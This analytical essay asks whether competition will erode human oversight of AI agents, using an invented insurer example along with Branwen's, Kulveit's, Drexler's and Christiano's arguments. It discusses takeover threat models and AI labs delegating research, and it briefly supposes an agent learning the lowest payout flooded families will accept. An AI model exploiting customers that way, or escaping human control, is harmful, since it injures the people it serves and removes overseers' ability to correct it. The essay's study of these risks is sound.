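If an insurer spends £2.50 per claim on five minutes of human checking, a competitor that skips the check can charge less or pay claims sooner. If enough companies respond by cutting their own reviews, human management could disappear without anyone deciding to end it.

### Why advisers turn into agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued against the popular idea of making AI safe by building only tools, which work out answers and leave every action to people. A route planner, for example, suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Branwen expects agents to outcompete tools, partly because they get things done faster and partly because they learn better.

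The argument about speed uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person takes up a share h of the total time and AI makes everything else s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s),

which can never exceed 1/h. Suppose a claim takes an hour, including five minutes of human review. If agents do the other 55 minutes of work ten times faster, the claim takes 10.5 minutes, and the review's share of the time rises from 8% to 48%. If they do it 100 times faster, the review's share is 90%. The supervisor works at the same speed as before, but every improvement in the agents increases the benefit of removing her.

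Branwen gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong move, increasingly decided games. Branwen also points to the US Air Force, which struggled to hire enough pilots to oversee its drones, and to signs that the work was leading those pilots to approve decisions without scrutiny.

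Chess suits the argument well because everyone can see who won. An insurer has no such clear result to show whether its supervisor or its valuation agent is the better judge of a damp carpet, so it could remove the supervisor too early or too late. High-frequency trading, another of Branwen's examples, supports both sides. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty software. Branwen's explanation is that no firm in that business could stay profitable with many people in the loop. But Knight also suffered competitively for failing to stop its software in time. The loss nearly destroyed the firm, and a competitor took it over the next year.

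The argument about learning is that an agent can choose which examples to study, how long to spend on a question and which experiment to run next. For example, a medical trial that adapts to its results as they arrive can often finish with a fraction of the patients a fixed trial needs. An agent can also act as a tool by only giving advice, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

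This is a good reason to let AI systems make choices while they learn, but most of these choices require no authority over the outside world. The valuation agent can pick which of last year's claims to study without access to a bank account. The exception is learning that depends on acting. An agent free to vary its offers could discover the lowest sum that flooded families will accept, and would do so sooner than an agent whose offers all need approval, but few customers would want an insurer to gain this advantage.

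Developers have since moved in the direction Branwen predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?* says this is because users want agents and building them makes business sense. Branwen grants that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the change in some fields, but the pressure to change remains.

### Losing influence without a rebellion

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could also lose control of their institutions even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. In its account, companies and governments serve people partly because of votes, laws and purchases, and partly because they need people in order to function. A company needs staff, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse, leave or ask for something in return.

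AI then does more of this work at a lower cost. Each institution has a reason to switch, because it may fall behind if it doesn't. As institutions switch, they need less cooperation from people, who lose the influence that their cooperation gave them. Suppose the insurer's board orders the claims department to reject every flood claim that contains a spelling mistake. Forty human handlers could refuse, strike or call a newspaper. Three supervisors with several hundred agents would have much less power to resist, and the agents could carry out the order by the next morning.

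These losses reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying against limits on it. A government funded by taxes on automated companies depends less on its citizens' earnings, so it has less reason to educate them or listen to them. If AI also produces much of what people read and watch, they may find it harder to agree on what has gone wrong. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people's loss of influence could become permanent.

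In an earlier version of this argument, Critch and Russell add that automated companies may prefer to deal with one another because the deals close faster. An insurer that insists on human approval might then lose its best garages, in addition to paying more for its reviews.

The most debatable step in the argument is that people who are needed less will have less influence. Most pensioners don't work, yet politicians in many democracies court them because they vote. Oil-rich states are less reassuring, since rulers funded by oil revenue have often governed without their people's consent. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and has remained one. If these comparisons are a guide, people's influence will depend a lot on how strong their legal and political rights are before their work loses its value.

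*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions another part of the argument, the assumption in scenarios of gradual disempowerment that AI keeps advancing without interruption. This is a lot to assume when the same scenarios have political and economic institutions decaying, because advanced AI depends on chip factories, power grids and investors who trust the courts. A partial breakdown might stop the process, though it would itself do harm.

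Approval points don't address the concern that Kulveit and colleagues raise. The insurer's supervisor could check every payment carefully, even though the board no longer needs anyone's agreement to change the rules the supervisor applies.

### Which decisions people can afford to keep

Drexler argues the opposite in two chapters of his 2019 report. One is about AI research, where the pressure to automate is strong. People can set the direction of automated research, monitor it and decide how to apply the results without taking part in each experiment, so their oversight need not slow it down much.

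In the other chapter, on strategic decisions, Drexler accepts that competition favours AI in fast, tactical decisions, but argues that in strategy the quality of a decision usually matters more than its speed. A system that can make an excellent decision can also offer people several excellent options. He expects senior decision-makers to hold on to their authority, which seems likely.

Amdahl's law supports his argument. When the head of claims spends two hours choosing a flood plan that runs for 30 days, her choice takes up less than 0.3% of the time, so a competitor would save almost no time by leaving it to an agent. Her choice doesn't have to cost much money either. If the three plans would cost £3 million, £3.02 million and £3.05 million, she can waste at most £50,000. She may also have a good reason to pick the most expensive plan, such as better treatment of customers without smartphones.

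The two hours she takes to decide matter more if competitors speed up. If they revised their plans every four hours, her decision would take half the available time. Drexler argues that people can choose the strategy and agents can still respond quickly. She can approve a plan that already specifies what the agents should do if the river rises again. This works only for events that somebody has foreseen, and it requires longer and more complicated plans, which are harder for her to judge.

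It can also be hard to tell which decisions are strategic. A sensible test is whether a decision is hard to reverse and restricts many later ones. Small delegated choices can together meet this test even when none does alone. Suppose ten builders each do 1,000 repairs a year for the insurer, and each needs at least 600 to stay in business. An agent assigns the jobs. Because the largest builder is slightly cheaper and quicker, the agent moves 5% of the other builders' remaining work to it each month, as its mandate allows. After ten months, the nine smaller builders are each working at a rate of just under 600 repairs a year. If they close, the head of claims will have only one builder to choose from when she negotiates next year's contract.

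The insurer can prevent this by having a person decide whether the total is acceptable. For instance, the software could stop assigning jobs to any builder whose share passes 25% until a person approves the larger share. That might take one meeting a year, and no supervisor would have to look at individual repairs. However, it is difficult to know in advance which totals to count.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that agents at Google DeepMind now control part of the lab's computing budget and choose experiments for the next Gemini model. A few thousand such choices may largely determine what the next model is like, even though each one looks tactical. The lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, explained that the lab doesn't reward the agents' written reasoning during training, so that people can read what the agents intend before they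 act. This is a useful precaution, provided someone reads the reasoning. DeepMind hasn't disclosed how much computing power the agents control, which decisions still need approval or how often people review them. Setting the size of the agents' budget is probably the most strategic of these decisions, and people can easily keep making it themselves.

### Two insurers, one of which stops checking

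Alder and Birch are two invented home insurers that use identical AI agents. Each has a million customers and pays 100,000 claims a year. Alder's supervisors review every payment, at a cost of £250,000 a year, while Birch has stopped reviewing. One payment in 100 is wrong before review, and Alder's supervisors notice 60% of the wrong ones. Each wrong payment is off by £600, with half too high and half too low.

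Alder spends £250,000 a year on reviewers, who correct 600 payments with errors totalling £360,000. Compared with Alder, Birch makes 300 more overpayments, which cost it £180,000, and 300 more underpayments, which save it £180,000. These errors cancel out in Birch's accounts, leaving it better off than Alder by the £250,000 it saved on reviewers.

That is only 25p per customer, so Birch is unlikely to win much business by cutting its prices. The pressure on Alder would come mainly from its own managers and shareholders, who can see a saving of £250,000 and no cost.

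Liability should correct this, since Birch owes its underpaid customers the missing money. Let r be the share of them who notice and complain successfully, and suppose each complaint costs Birch £500 to handle on top of the £600 it owes. Then

Birch's advantage = £250,000 − 300 × r × £1,100.

If one underpaid customer in ten complains, Birch still gains £217,000 by dropping the review. The gain disappears only when about 76% complain, and most people don't know what a fair price for their carpet would be. Liability works much better if a regulator makes Birch search its own records and repay everyone, because dropping the review then leaves Birch £80,000 worse off.

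Rare failures could also reverse the advantage. Suppose a hidden fault in the valuation agent would force an insurer to reopen a year's claims, at a cost of £200 each or £20 million in total. The chance of this is one in 50 a year at Birch, where nobody reads claims, but one in 200 at Alder, because its supervisors would probably notice the pattern early. The difference averages £300,000 a year, so another company that insured both against such a failure should charge Birch about that much more than Alder. Birch would then do better to bring back its reviewers.

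However, Birch may decide not to buy the cover. It has a 90% chance of getting through five years without the failure, and throughout it will look like the better-run company. Alder may well have copied Birch by then, mistaking its luck for good management. This seems a more realistic danger than a price war.

Customers can punish Birch if they know what it has done. Birch makes a profit of £20 per customer, so losing 12,500 of them (1.25%) would wipe out its advantage, and one bad newspaper story might be enough to cause that. A housing association that insures thousands of flats could also demand human review in its contract and check the records. A family comparing prices online has no comparable way to check, even if the website says "human in the loop".

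A legal duty to review payments removes the advantage most directly, because both companies then have the same costs. But if Birch has only a 5% chance of getting caught each year, the fine has to exceed £5 million to deter it. If the law only requires a person to approve each payment, Birch can comply for £25,000 a year by hiring people to click through them in 30 seconds each. A duty to catch a certain share of planted errors would be harder to satisfy cheaply. The EU's AI Act would not help, since its oversight duties don't cover claims handling.

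Without depending on anyone else, Alder could also have monitors check every payment, at 4.5p each including the supervisor's time on the alarms, and have her read a random 300 approved claims a month. This would cost about £13,500 a year, or just over a penny per customer. If the monitors catch as many mistakes as the supervisors did, Birch's advantage almost vanishes. Competition is therefore a serious threat to the human review of every payment, but much less of a threat to the work of setting limits, choosing plans and checking samples. Managers may still cut that work through neglect, but competition wouldn't be the reason.

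### How far AI companies have handed over their own work

AI companies probably feel more pressure to automate than insurers do, and they have the best agents. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, concluded that AI was not significantly accelerating AI research and development end to end. AI was automating some components, but humans remained involved.

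AI has taken over most of the code writing at Google, but people still guide most of the work. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), heavily AI-written code changes rose from about 44% of the total in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. If both figures refer to the same set of changes, at least 79% were heavily AI-written and also needed a person to guide or contribute to them.

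The 88% figure doesn't measure how much the guidance mattered. An engineer who redesigns a faulty plan and one who types "try again" twice might both count as guiding the AI. A percentage also may not reflect changes in the amount of work. If Google made three times as many code changes and people steered 60% of them, they would be steering about twice as many as now, but there would be ten times as many changes that nobody steered.

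In an interview published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu's claim is compatible with the October report, because AI could help a lot with debugging and with producing variants of a model without making research as a whole much faster. Kavukcuoglu also had a reason to present the lab's progress favourably, since Google's parent company plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year. The October finding is therefore better evidence about the pace of research, although it can't rule out a change since then.

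Kavukcuoglu promised that Google would keep human oversight and did not claim that the loop runs on its own, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026). At Anthropic, people seem to have handed over some of the direction of research as well as its execution. The company said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). This is evidence against Drexler's view that people will keep directing research, unless most of that 26% consists of small projects within limits that people have set.

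### Slow institutions and fast forecasts

Outside the AI companies, the transfer of decisions may be much slower. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects on society will depend on how fast people and organisations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which treats AI as a transformative technology like electricity.

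They also see a widening gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. If the gap lasts, people will keep an advantage in the kind of judgement that strategic decisions need. But the result applies only to the agents they tested, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve.

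Slow institutions give people time, but they don't guarantee that people will keep making the decisions. Kapoor and colleagues themselves want to reform institutions so that society benefits from AI sooner, including by making drug testing faster. Some companies have handed decisions to AI without needing such reform. Insurance isn't known as a reckless industry, yet in 2025 Allianz was already settling about half of its German pet insurance claims without a human.

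Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, expects much less time. He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, and in November he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He put the risk for the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also estimated a one-in-three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing a government could exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

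These are one expert's judgements, and no experiment can confirm them. They deserve attention partly because Christiano used to expect something slower. Kulveit and colleagues recount that in 2019 he argued that a sudden loss of control was unlikely and worried about a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which AI gets better at giving people what they can measure. Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that Christiano now says he has seen roughly what he would expect to see shortly before something very bad happened.

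If Christiano is right about the next few years, good management at an insurer would offer little protection, because the danger would come from systems inside the AI companies. He also gives competition a larger role than Drexler did. He wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can keep their models and research secret. Otherwise, he warns, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still developing, and the American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. People would formally keep the most strategic decision, whether to continue, but would feel unable to stop.

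An agreement among AI companies to limit their models' capabilities would work like a legal duty on both Alder and Birch, since no company would fall behind by complying. It would also have the same weaknesses, because a company that refused to join would gain an advantage and somebody would have to check that the members complied. The limit would still leave companies free to decide how much authority to give models below it, including whether to let them choose the experiments that produce the next models.
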